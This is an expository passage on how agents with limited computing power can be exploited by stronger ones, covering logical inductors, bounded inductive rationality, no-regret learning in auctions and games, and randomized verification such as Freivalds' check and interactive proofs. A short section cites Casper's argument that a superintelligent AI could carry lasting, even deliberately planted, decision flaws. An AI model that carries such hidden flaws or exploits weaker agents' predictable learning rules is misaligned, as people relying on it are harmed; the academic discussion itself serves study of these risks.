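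Suitable prices exist only if each trader changes its orders gradually as prices change. Suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares of a statement at price p, and another buys 10 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so the agent takes no risk. If the statement is true, the first trader gains $1 and the second loses $1. If the second trader's budget was $1, it now drops out, and the price of similar statements rises to 70 cents, where the first trader stops buying. In this way, the agent learns from the traders that have been right.

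The resulting prices have sensible properties that Garrabrant and colleagues did not build in individually. For example, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the agent eventually prices a share in "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. Otherwise, an efficient trader could profit by buying or selling such shares every day.

However, the guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader that takes a million dollars and then stops has not exploited the agent in the technical sense, because its profits have a limit. No program can compute in general how long the agent will take to price provable statements close to $1. A program that could do so could also identify unprovable statements, by checking whether their prices were still too low after that time. The known algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, and it has no way to choose which questions to spend time on.

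The guarantee also doesn't cover traders with more computing power. Suppose that on each day n, the agent prices ten shares, one for each possible value of the digit of π at position 2^n, and the correct share pays $1. If the agent cannot predict these digits, it will end up charging about 10 cents per share. A trader with enough time to compute the digit can buy the correct share and make about 90 cents every day.

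### Learning which promises to trust

Logical inductors set prices but do not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that faces one decision after another. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent learns from a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may ignore it only if it repeatedly tests the hypothesis by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows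 without limit.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis's bid is the reward it promises, capped at its wealth. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth, and adds the reward received. Suppose one hypothesis recommends keeping the budget, which is worth 0.6, and promises 0.6. Another recommends accepting a seller's offer and promises 0.9, but the offer is worth only 0.5. Both start with a wealth of 2.

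| Round | Bid for the seller's offer | Reward | Wealth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In round 5 the second hypothesis can bid only 0.5, so the first wins with 0.6 and the agent keeps its budget. By then the agent has lost 0.4 in rewards. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so the agent will occasionally try the seller again in case the offer has improved.

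Oesterheld and colleagues prove from the two conditions that if some option always guarantees a given reward, and a fast program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. An agent that can always decline to trade will therefore not lose money on average in the long run.

A guarantee that holds only on average still allows total losses to grow without limit. An agent that lost a dollar in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost $1,000 after a million rounds, yet its average loss would be shrinking toward zero. The auction has a much tighter limit. With the allowances that Oesterheld and colleagues give as an example, the agent's rewards fall short of its estimates by at most about 24 in total over a million rounds. But that limit keeps rising, though more and more slowly, so this theorem doesn't rule out an adversary that gains a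 little forever. The theorem differs in this and other ways from regret guarantees, which compare an agent's results with those of the best fixed choice.

### Exploitable by whom

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it can handle. Otherwise, some hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent was about to reject, and predict a reward slightly above the agent's estimate. The agent would never follow this advice, so it could never collect evidence against it. In the long run, the agent needs only a little extra power. If the hypotheses can use g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as its designer likes.

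A logical inductor is safe in the long run from every efficient trader, but it may lose 90 cents a day to a slower and more powerful one. Anyone who claims that advanced AI will be exploitable therefore has to specify the adversary's computing power, what it knows, and how long it has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues from this relation that a sufficiently capable agent will look *efficient* to weaker ones. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and a subject area, if the observer can't predict in which direction the agent's estimates are wrong and can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it uses. For example, a top chess program may make mistakes, but an ordinary player watching it can't tell which moves they are.

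The argument for expecting an advanced AI system to correct weaknesses that people can find is that a stronger agent can repeat a weaker one's reasoning. If a person can work out that an AI system overvalues best-seller badges, a system that reasons better than the person should be able to work it out too, and correct for it. But the system has to look for the weakness, and a person who spends a year studying it may give it more thought than the system ever has, even if the system would have found it within an hour of looking.

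Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that such weaknesses could persist even in a superintelligent system. Casper defines an *Achilles heel* as a lasting decision-making flaw that designers or training can introduce and that causes failures in unusual situations but little harm in ordinary ones. Such a flaw persists partly because it rarely does harm, so the system has little reason to remove it.

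One of Casper's examples is a game against a predictor that has read the agent's program. The predictor puts $3 in the box it expects the agent to leave and a $1 charge in the box it expects the agent to take. It always predicts correctly, so the agent loses $1 every round.

Some agents would keep playing. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an option only by what choosing it would bring about, and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. If it thinks there is a probability p that the charge is in box A, the two boxes look worth

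A: 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

B: 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

These add up to $2 for any p, so the agent always values at least one of the boxes at $1 or more. It expects to gain at least $1 from a game in which it always loses $1. Faster hardware would not help, because the agent is applying a faulty rule correctly. The kind of agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe would learn to stop playing, as long as it could decline.

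Casper hypothesizes that a highly capable system *can* have such flaws, including deliberately planted ones. Yudkowsky makes a claim about how a sufficiently capable system will look to a less capable observer. The two conflict only if a system can be capable enough to look efficient in nearly every situation and still have a flaw that a weaker observer can find. Casper supports the hypothesis with thought experiments, not tests on real systems, and says that evidence that advanced systems could rarely or never be built with such flaws would refute it. Efficiency is also relative to a subject area, so a system that looks efficient at chess might not look efficient when it bargains with someone who has read its program.

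### Experiments on people

People are inconsistent in many well-documented ways, but Arkes and colleagues found no demonstrated case of a person being continually exploited as a money pump. They searched for such cases and found 107 articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with circular preferences, none of which contained one.

They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate. Only four tested whether reversals cost people money. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published the first in 1985, followed by Chu and Chu in 1990, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003, and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. In each experiment, participants who reversed their preferences faced *arbitrage*, a series of trades like the one with the safe bet and the long shot.

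| Experiment | Before or early on | After arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 1985 | Few reversals | No fewer reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two transactions | 39 reversals | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on transactions | 55 reversals | 1, after three transactions |
| Cherry and colleagues, 2003 | 33% reversed | About half that after three rounds, below 5% after nine |
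| Cherry and Shogren, 2007 | Not given | 2 of 54 people still reversed after three rounds |

Nobody has found a human money pump, but that may be because hardly anyone has tried. For preference reversals, there were only four attempts in 1,036 articles, or about 0.4 percent. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and others may have found nothing and been unable to publish. To check for missed studies, one of the team wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers. The replies named ten studies, but only one new study was worth pursuing, and its participants had made hypothetical bets.

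But in the four attempts, traders did take money from people, and most people soon noticed and stopped making the error. They could notice because the conditions were ideal for learning. The same kind of trade came up again within minutes, and each loss was obvious.

People learn less reliably from experience without such losses. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals became rarer over repeated auctions in some studies. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money but no arbitrage. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher.

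An adversary who can find new victims can also keep profiting even if each victim learns. If a third of people reverse their preferences and each reversal is worth $2, a trader who approaches 1,000 strangers once each takes in about $660. If approaching them cost less than that, the trader has profited from a predictable error without turning anyone into a money pump.

Arkes and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may often be unrelated to doing badly. They cite *Does Consistency Predict Accuracy of Beliefs?* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2010), which surveyed 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Each gave several probabilities that should have been consistent with one another. Consistency did not correlate with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, with more than 800 participants, people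 whose preferences changed over time earned more on average than people whose preferences did not. Neither study included anyone trying to profit from the inconsistencies, so they are evidence about how much inconsistency harms people in everyday life, not about how much it harms them when someone tries to exploit it.

### When markets protect inconsistent buyers

The trader in the first example could charge $5 for the long shot and pay $3 for the safe bet because the customer had no one else to trade with. Suppose many traders compete, so that the gambles sell for what they are worth, $3.85 for the long shot and $3.86 for the safe bet. The customer buys the long shot for $3.85, pays one cent to swap it for the safe bet, and sells that for $3.86, losing nothing. Whenever each item has a single price at which anyone can buy or sell, every trade exchanges things of equal market value, so a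 person who ends up with the goods they started with also ends up with the same money.

In real markets, both prices and preferences change. The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv studied this harder case in *Safety in Markets* (2007), using a model of a competitive economy whose consumers may have preferences that change over time and may be wrong about how they will behave later. They proved that no consumer in such an economy makes a series of trades whose only effect is to leave them owning less, though a monopolist could lead the same consumer into one. Competition does not protect consumers from other kinds of loss, such as spending their savings too soon and regretting it, even though they paid a fair price for everything they bought.

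A single seller can do substantial harm to buyers who use a poor rule. In *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008), Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler study how profit-seeking traders can get such buyers to accept harmful deals. Suppose a lottery has a 10 percent chance of paying $100, so it is worth $10 on average, and buyers judge it by the result of one past draw. If the price is $50, the one buyer in ten who happens to see a win will pay it. The seller makes $40 on average from that buyer, or $4 for each person approached. Buyers who knew the odds and cared only about the average payout would never pay more than $10.

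A rival could undercut the seller by offering the same lottery for $12. But that helps buyers only if they can tell that the two lotteries are the same.

### Products too complex to check

Some financial products are hard to compare because checking them takes too much computation. Suppose a bank owns 100 loans and knows that ten of them will default. It divides the loans into ten bundles of ten and sells each bundle with a promise to pay $100 unless three or more of its loans default. If the bank assigns the loans at random, a bundle has a 6 percent chance of failing, so it is worth about $94. But the bank can put three bad loans into each of three bundles and the last one into a fourth. Three of the ten bundles then fail, and the average bundle is worth only $70. Buyers who pay $94 per bundle lose $240 in total.

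In this small example, no amount of computing power would help a buyer who didn't know which loans were bad. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, analyzes a version in which computing power would help. In their model each asset goes into many bundles, and if the seller cheats, some group of bundles shares an unusually large number of the same assets. A buyer with unlimited computing power could search for such a group and refuse to buy if they found one.

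For a real buyer, the search resembles looking for 300 mutual friends in a large social network. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method can find the hidden group, and show that a seller can then cheat undetected. Bundling loans is supposed to reduce the advantage of a seller who knows more than the buyer, but in this model it can increase that advantage. Their assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires the search to be hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

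The bank already knows the answer to the problem it sets, just as someone who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product. But its customers can protect themselves without solving the problem, by insisting that a public lottery assign the loans to the bundles. A lottery takes almost no computation, and it stops the bank from choosing which loans go in which bundle.

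## How a limited player fares against a stronger opponent in games

Unpredictable choices can protect a player, just as the lottery protects the bank's customers because the bank cannot predict it. In some games, such choices make a very simple player safe from opponents with unlimited computing power. In other games, an opponent can profit steadily from players whose learning methods have strong mathematical guarantees.

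### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, Rosa and Carl each secretly choose heads or tails and then reveal their choices. Rosa wins $1 from Carl if the choices match, and Carl wins $1 from Rosa if they differ.

Suppose Carl alternates between heads and tails. Once Rosa notices, she wins every round. A more complicated pattern only takes her longer to learn, and if she knows Carl's rule, she can work out his next choice as easily as he can. But if Carl flips a fair coin each round, Rosa wins half the time on average whatever she does, even if she has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how he plays. Carl needs only one random bit per round and no memory.

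The coin has to be unpredictable. People who try to act randomly tend to switch too often. If Carl switches from his last choice 60 percent of the time, he still plays heads and tails equally often, but Rosa can win 60 percent of the rounds by always expecting a switch. That earns her an average of 20 cents a round.

Flipping a coin also means Carl breaks even against everyone, including opponents he could beat. To win money from someone who favors heads, he has to favor tails, which makes him predictable too.

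Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite zero-sum game for two players has a *value* v, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee. The *exploitability* of a strategy s is how far a perfect opponent can push its payoff below that value:

exploitability(s) = v − min u(s, t), over all opposing strategies t

where u(s, t) is the average payoff of s against t. The value of matching pennies is zero. If Carl plays heads with probability p, Rosa's best reply is always to choose his more common side, which costs him |2p − 1| dollars a round. His exploitability is therefore zero for a fair coin, 20 cents if he plays heads 60 percent of the time, and $1 if he always plays heads.

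According to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, each player in such a game has a strategy with zero exploitability. A player with limited computing power can therefore avoid being exploitable unless every such strategy is too hard for it to find or too large for it to use.

### A nearly solved poker game

Kroer and Sandholm (2020) point out in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* that a poker player who bets only with good cards reveals a good hand with every bet. A safe strategy has to include some bluffing, and in a small enough game we can calculate how much.

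Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts $1 into the pot and gets one card. Suppose Rosa has the queen and does not bet. Carl has the king or the jack, with equal probability, and can bet $1. Rosa must then either fold or add $1 to see his card. If she calls, she wins $3 against the jack and loses $1 against the king. Carl always bets with the king, and he bluffs with the jack with probability b. Calling and folding are equally good for Rosa when

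3 × b = 1 × 1, so b = 1/3

If Carl bluffs more often than that, Rosa gains by always calling. If he bluffs less often, she gains by always folding.

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 points at which a player must make a decision. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for the whole game. An opponent who exploited it perfectly would win, on average, just under a thousandth of a big blind (the compulsory bet that sets the stakes) per hand. With a $10 big blind, that is about 1 cent per hand, or $2 an hour at 200 hands an hour. Bowling and colleagues calculated that someone could play for a lifetime without being able to tell this strategy from a perfect one, because luck affects the results much more.

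Finding the strategy took about 900 years of processor time, spread over thousands of processors. Using it takes very little computation, because the player only looks up the current situation in a table of about 11 terabytes. A limited player can therefore be almost unexploitable in a very large game if someone else has done the hard computation in advance. But this game suits the method unusually well, because the rules never change and the player faces a single opponent with exactly opposed interests.

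### Learning with little regret

A player who meets an unfamiliar game has no such table but can learn from experience. Computer scientists often judge learning methods by their *regret*, which is how much worse the player did than if it had chosen the best single option every time. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that any rule for choosing among options without randomness fails badly against an opponent who can predict the player's choices. This includes the rule of picking whichever option has done best so far. In each round, the opponent can make the predicted option score 0 and all the others score 1. The player then scores nothing, while always choosing one particular option would have scored 1 in at least half the rounds.

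The best-known solution is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge. Suppose there are N options and T rounds, and in each round every option has a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × loss).

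The number η is the learning rate. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) gives the standard choice and the resulting guarantee:

η = √(8 ln N / T)

expected regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an option's weight by about 4 percent. The regret is at most √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107. If the best option has a total loss of 3,000, the player's expected loss is at most about 3,107. With a million options, the regret bound rises only to about 263, but the program has to update a million weights every round.

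The proof follows the total of all the weights, which starts at N. Let M be the player's total expected loss and B the total loss of the best option. If the player's expected loss in a round is m, a standard inequality shows that the round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8). After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηM + Tη²/8). It is also at least as large as the best option's own weight, e^(−ηB). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

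M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) states for losses of any size. The first term is the cost of learning too slowly, and the second is the cost of overreacting to each round. In the example above, each comes to about 54. No algorithm can make the worst-case regret grow more slowly than √(T ln N), according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

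The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and all its weights, as long as the opponent cannot predict the random draw. In zero-sum games, it also limits how much any opponent can win. For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the bound is 59 when losses run from 0 to 1. Carl actually wins or loses $1 each round, a range twice as wide, so he can expect to lose at most $118. That is about 1.2 cents a round, and the limit per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

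The opponent may be able to win some of this money. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two ways to do it in zero-sum games. The opponent can profit while the learner is still giving up its bad options, and later from the learner's delay in responding to changes. But the learner's regret caps the total profit from both.

### Selling to a no-regret buyer

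Buyers and sellers can both gain from a sale, so their game is not zero-sum. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer that uses a no-regret algorithm to choose its bids. They proved that the seller can take nearly all the surplus from a large class of such buyers.

The class consists of *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best option's. It includes multiplicative weights and several other common methods.

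In one of their examples, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter, and $1 in the other quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 in total. Instead, the seller lets the buyer bid either nothing or $1. A $1 bid gets the item for free in the first 600 rounds and costs the buyer the full dollar after that.

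| Value of the item | Recorded gain per free round | Recorded loss per paid round | When the buyer stops bidding $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25¢ | 25¢ | 75¢ | After round 800 |
| 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ | At the end, after round 1,200 |
| $1 | $1 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays $1 every time, or $200 in total. In the last 400 rounds, it pays $1 about half the time, for another $200. The seller makes $400, a third more than with the best fixed price. With more options and carefully timed price changes, the seller can take nearly all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer.

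When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer pays twice its value for 600 rounds because the profits from the free period keep its record positive. It ends up with zero, the same as if it had never bid, so by the usual measure it has no regret. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer's behavior looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer cannot tell from the record alone whether the high prices are temporary.

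The seller needs hardly any computing power for this. It sets the whole schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works regardless of how likely each value is. Its advantage comes from planning ahead against a buyer that considers only past rounds. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

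The buyer can reduce its loss by never bidding more than the item is worth to it. The seller then cannot use free items to lure it into bidding $1 when the value is lower. The seller can still earn more than with a fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later, which earns $350 in this example.

Some other no-regret algorithms resist this exploitation. When the item was worth 50 cents, the exploited buyer would have done better to bid as it did when the item was worth 25 cents, where it stopped bidding after round 800. Braverman and colleagues constructed a no-regret algorithm that also does at least nearly as well as it would have by bidding as if the item were worth less. Over a long game, no seller can earn appreciably more from a buyer using this algorithm than by charging the best fixed price.

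These theorems do not show that sellers have used such schemes. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with no-regret learning. But an algorithm can be no-regret without being mean-based, so we cannot infer from the study how many of those bidders a seller could exploit.

### Swap regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis from auctions to games in general. It compared the opponent's earnings with the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy (possibly a random mix of actions) and letting the learner choose the best reply.

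The following game is a version of one of their examples. Rosa chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first. Carl uses a mean-based algorithm to choose the column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. Rosa profits only when she plays Bottom and Carl plays Right, but if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, Carl prefers Middle. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she averages at most zero.

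Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and Rosa plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows how much Carl would have earned in total from each option if he had chosen it every time.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

If Carl always takes the option with the best total so far, he plays Left until about round 550 and then switches to Right. Middle is better for him throughout the second half, but he avoids it because it did poorly in the first half. Rosa earns 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of about 900.

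Carl finishes with about zero points, and playing any single option throughout would not have given him more, so he has no regret in the ordinary sense. But if he had replaced every Right with Middle, he would have gained 450 points. This is his *swap regret*, the most he could have gained by replacing each option with another every time he played it.

Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret is small, no opponent can average appreciably more than the Stackelberg value in a long game. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm that does not keep swap regret small, there is some game in which an opponent can keep earning more than that value. When the learner has only two options, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret, so Rosa's trick needs at least three options.

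The protection takes little extra computation. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret by running a separate copy for each option. Each copy learns what would have been better when the player chose its option. With ten options, that means running ten copies of a fast program. A mean-based learner is therefore exploitable because of the rule its designers chose, since a computer that can run that rule could usually run a safer one.

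However, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that insisting on low swap regret can lower a learner's own reward in some games. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, note that in some repeated contracts and price competitions, both sides can benefit when one steers the other, a mean-based learner. In such games, a learner may increase its own payoff by letting its opponent profit.

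It can also be hard for the opponent to find the best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always come close to the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, even when the opponent knows the learner's rule exactly. But the opponent may not need the best sequence, and Rosa's two-stage plan takes almost no computation. The theorem protects learners only in games where good plans are as hard to find as the best one.

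Learners may also be able to mislead an opponent. In a proof in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a learner acts as if it had different payoffs and punishes the opponent for choosing what is really its best strategy. The opponent abandons that strategy even though it started with correct advice about the game.

When several learners face the same opponent, it may profit from manipulating them as a group even if each has low swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of an online marketplace's owner manipulating its sellers' pricing programs. They found algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but the algorithms have to compute an equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which probably takes too long in large games.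 Collina and colleagues also proved that no fast alternative exists, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding equilibria. Limited computation is therefore an obstacle to defense here, unlike in Carl's case. If the sellers could share private random numbers, the problem would reduce to the easier one with a single learner, but competitors may not trust one another enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

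### Players with little memory

A common way to model a player with limited memory is as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its observations determine its next state. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) trace this approach to the game theorist Abraham Neyman.

In 1993 Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that when two automata play a repeated zero-sum game, the larger one has no lasting advantage unless its number of states is exponential in the number of states of the smaller one. Each player can choose an automaton at random and in secret, but the automaton then runs without further randomness.

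Matching pennies helps show why. Suppose Carl flips a coin 300 times in advance and builds a machine with 300 states that repeats the results forever. Rosa knows everything about it except the results. To predict all of Carl's later choices, her machine must distinguish 2^300 possible lists, so it needs at least 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. With only about 300,000 states, it could store the first ten flips and keep track of its place in the list. It would then win 10 of every 300 rounds for certain and break even on the rest, gaining about 3 cents a round.

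However, a computer memory of just 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, has 2^300 possible states. Any phone could store Carl's list and win every round from the 301st on. An opponent can therefore have exponentially more states than Carl with only a little more hardware, so the need for that many states offers him little protection against a real opponent with an ordinary computer. Carl would be much safer flipping a new coin each round.

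A player with little memory can also do well because the opponent isn't trying to exploit it. Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, simulated a zero-sum game in which a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. The poacher gains a point for finding a rhino but loses a point if the ranger is at the same site. Against a ranger who played an equilibrium strategy rather than trying to exploit the poacher, a poacher who could remember ten observations of the ranger's visits did about as well as poachers with unlimited memory.

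One setting shows why this happens. The chances of finding a rhino at the four sites were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the equilibrium ranger visited them with probabilities of 0.08, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.39. At the last site, the poacher can expect 0.61 × 0.8 − 0.39, or about 0.10 points. The other three sites are also worth about 0.10, so the poacher does about equally well at any of them.

Such a poacher can still be exploited. An equilibrium ranger protects itself but does not take advantage of the poacher's habits. Liu and Halpern found that poachers with little memory tend toward *probability matching*, visiting each site in proportion to its chance of having a rhino. A poacher who always did this would go to the last site 40 percent of the time, and a ranger who waited there every round would hold the poacher to an average of −0.12 points. Since the value of the game is 0.10, the poacher's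 exploitability is 0.22.

More memory can make a player easier to exploit. Liu and Halpern also tested a ranger that remembered every earlier round and used the poacher's past visits to choose the site where a catch would be most valuable. Each new round hardly changed estimates based on so much history, so the ranger tended to return to the same site. A poacher that remembered only ten observations, and gave extra weight to being caught, avoided the ranger and did extremely well. Like the buyer that kept paying too much, this ranger relied heavily on a record that its opponent could influence.

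### Players who look only a few moves ahead

Many game programs, including chess programs, save computation by looking a few moves ahead and then estimating how good each resulting position is. Kroer and Sandholm calculated how much a perfect opponent who knew those estimates could win from a player like this in two small poker games, Kuhn poker and a four-card game they call KJ.

Kroer and Sandholm first gave the limited player the exact value of every position when both sides play perfectly. In Kuhn poker, a perfect first player could still exploit a second player who looked one step ahead, but one who looked two steps ahead lost nothing beyond the value of the game. When the researchers added random errors to these values, the limited player's losses in Kuhn poker grew steadily with the size of the errors, whether the player looked one step ahead or two. In the game KJ, looking two steps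 ahead instead of one helped a good deal when the errors were small, but in one version of the experiment it made little difference when they were large.

Matching pennies shows that a player can know exactly what each action is worth and still be exploited. When both sides play perfectly, heads and tails are each worth zero. A player who compares only these values has no reason to prefer flipping a fair coin to always choosing heads, which loses every round to an opponent who notices. In games with hidden information, a player needs to know how often to take each action as well as what it is worth.

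The opponent in these experiments could analyze the whole game and knew exactly how the limited player judged each position. Kroer and Sandholm proved that finding the best way to exploit such a player is NP-hard in most versions of the problem. Their program usually solved KJ, which has 199 positions, in under two seconds, but it failed to solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours. They warn that an opponent who is wrong about the player's estimates may become exploitable in turn.

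Later poker programs used a safer way to stop searching early. Where the search ends, the program considers several ways each player might continue instead of relying on a single estimate, so it cannot assume that the opponent will play in the way that suits the program best. Kroer and Sandholm report that with enough of these continuations, the method provably approaches perfect play in two-player zero-sum games, and that a small number works very well in practice. It was the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to play no-limit hold'em against several opponents at a superhuman level.

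## How a limited agent can check the claims of a stronger one

An opponent with more computing power may also try to profit from claims that a weaker agent cannot work out for itself, as the bank could with its bundles of loans. But checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 with one multiplication, without trusting the person who found the factors or knowing how they did it.

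### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B, the standard method does n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in all. Suppose a stronger agent supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without computing the product:

1. Choose a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
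2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the columns from steps 2 and 3 differ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The stronger agent claims that the product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), but the last entry should be 20. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (10, 20) and step 3 gives (10, 21), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10) and the wrong answer passes.

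A correct product always passes, and a wrong one fails at least half the time. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if multiplying AB − C by r gives zero in every row. If every digit of r except the j-th stays fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the result in row i by d, so at most one of the two values can give zero there. C therefore fails for at least half of all possible columns r.

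The chance that a wrong product passes 20 independent trials is at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, at n² multiplications each, so 20 trials take 60n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 6 billion, compared with a trillion to multiply the matrices by the standard method. The known faster methods still take more than n² steps, so the check takes less computation when the matrices are large enough.

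This guarantee holds however powerful the other agent is, as long as it cannot predict r. Random choices protect the weaker player in matching pennies in the same way. If the other agent knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can also test some claims by asking questions. Suppose Rosa says that two wines taste different, but Carl can't tell them apart. Carl flips a coin out of her sight to choose a wine, pours it, and asks her which it is. He repeats this 20 times. If the wines are the same, she has less than one chance in a million of being right every time. So if she gets all 20 right, Carl has good reason to believe the wines differ, even though he can't taste the difference.

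In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff made this idea precise by introducing *interactive proofs*. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that has only polynomial time but can make random choices. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

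IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir completed the proof that the two classes are the same. PSPACE includes every problem in NP and questions such as who wins a game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. A prover can therefore convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer even if the checker would need exponential time to find it alone.

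The proof relies on a way to check enormous sums. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, but two variables are enough to show the method. The formula g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy takes the values 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the correct total is 9.

1. The prover states the total and gives a formula for the part of it that belongs to each x. The correct formula is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 2. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 7, which add up to 9.
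2. A prover who claims that the total is 10 has to give a different formula, such as 6x + 2, so that the two values add up to 10.
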